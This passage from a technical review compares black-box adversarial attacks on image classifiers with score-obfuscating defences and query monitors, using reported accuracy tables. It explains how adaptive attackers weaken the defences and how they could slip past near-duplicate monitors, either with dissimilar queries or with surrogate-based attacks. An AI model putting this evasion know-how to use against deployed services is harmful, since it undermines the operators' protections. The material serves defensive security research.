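Up to a perturbation size of 1.5, RamBo caused almost no misclassification beyond the images that the network already got wrong. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to concentrate on attacks that use scores. At 2.5, however, a defender who looked only at the Square Attack results would expect 36.5% misclassification but could face nearly 90% from RamBo, without extra queries.

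AAA can also be added to an adversarially trained network. At an L2 budget of 2.5, adding it raised accuracy under Square Attack from 25.2% to 73.7%. Adversarial training increased the smallest perturbation needed for misclassification, but the extra 48.5 points came from AAA keeping Square Attack from finding perturbations that it had found without AAA.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who suspect that the scores are misleading can change how they use them, which weakens some of these defences much more than others. Fu and colleagues tested the standard Square Attack and three modified versions, tuned to favour the attacker, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table shows the accuracy after the standard attack and the lowest accuracy after any of the four attacks. The L-infinity tests used 2,500 queries and the L2 tests 1,500.

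| Defence | L-infinity 0.05, standard | Lowest | L2 10, standard | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 70.7% | 50.6% |
| AAA, sawtooth version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 87.4% | 26.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% | 85.9% | 70.6% |

The sawtooth version of AAA is the best defence against the standard attack, but once the attacker adapts, it is better only than no defence. Dashed Line Defense then performs best. Fu and colleagues call its result an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by switching strategy, but this is true only among the four attacks and the defences in the table. A fifth attack could lower the accuracy further, and 98.4% of the pictures are known to have a perturbation within the L-infinity budget that changes the label.

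They also prove that the standard attack almost never succeeds against a random version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. If every step changes the margin by less than 0.5, the starting margin is at least 6 and the two rules are equally likely, the success rate is at most (1/2)¹¹, or 0.05%. The measured success rate against the random version was about 30%. The theorem's assumptions evidently don't describe Square Attack, whose early steps can change the margin by much more than 0.5.

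Defenders have two main replies. Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and would need queries and effort to find out. This is partly convincing where each query costs money or puts the attacker's account at risk, but the attacker's ignorance protects a service only while the defence stays secret or unusual. The gradient confusion paper argues that repeated queries can average out random noise but not a fixed bias. In its adaptive tests on the vision transformer, the more successful of two modified attacks reached 30.1% against gradient confusion, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA-sine. The unmodified Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion, so 30.1% isn't the worst case if both tests used the same L-infinity budget.

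### Watching for near-duplicate queries

A service can also check the pictures it receives instead of changing its answers. During an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, every query is within 0.05 of the original, so no two queries differ by more than 0.1 in any element. Unrelated photographs almost always differ by much more. A monitor can therefore store past queries and raise an alarm when too many new ones closely resemble them. Blacklight, an early example, compares compact fingerprints instead of whole pictures to keep the search fast. Query Provenance Analysis, from 2025, also uses the query history to recognise an attack.

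It is hard to tell attackers from users who send similar pictures for ordinary reasons, such as frames from one video or several edits of the same photograph. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. A service that receives ten million harmless pictures a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. A high detection rate is therefore hard to judge without the false-alarm rate on the service's own traffic. Attackers can also adapt by making their queries look less alike or less connected.

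Fu and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate line of defence because it limits the number of queries. It does not change the classifier's boundary or scores. Its value therefore depends on how much an attacker can do before the alarm is raised, and Chen and colleagues' results for Square Attack after 100 queries give an idea of this.

| Network | Accuracy without an attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
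|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, budget 8/255 | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 87.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, budget 4/255 | 77.1% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 51.1% |

A monitor that stopped every attack after 100 queries would prevent most of the later damage to the ordinary networks, but the CIFAR-10 network would already misclassify about 61% of the pictures. To do much better, the monitor would have to react within a few dozen queries. With adversarial training, the first 100 queries do far less harm, so a monitor that reacted more slowly and raised fewer false alarms would be enough. A monitor that looks for repetition could not detect an attack built entirely on surrogates, because such an attack needs only one query to the service.
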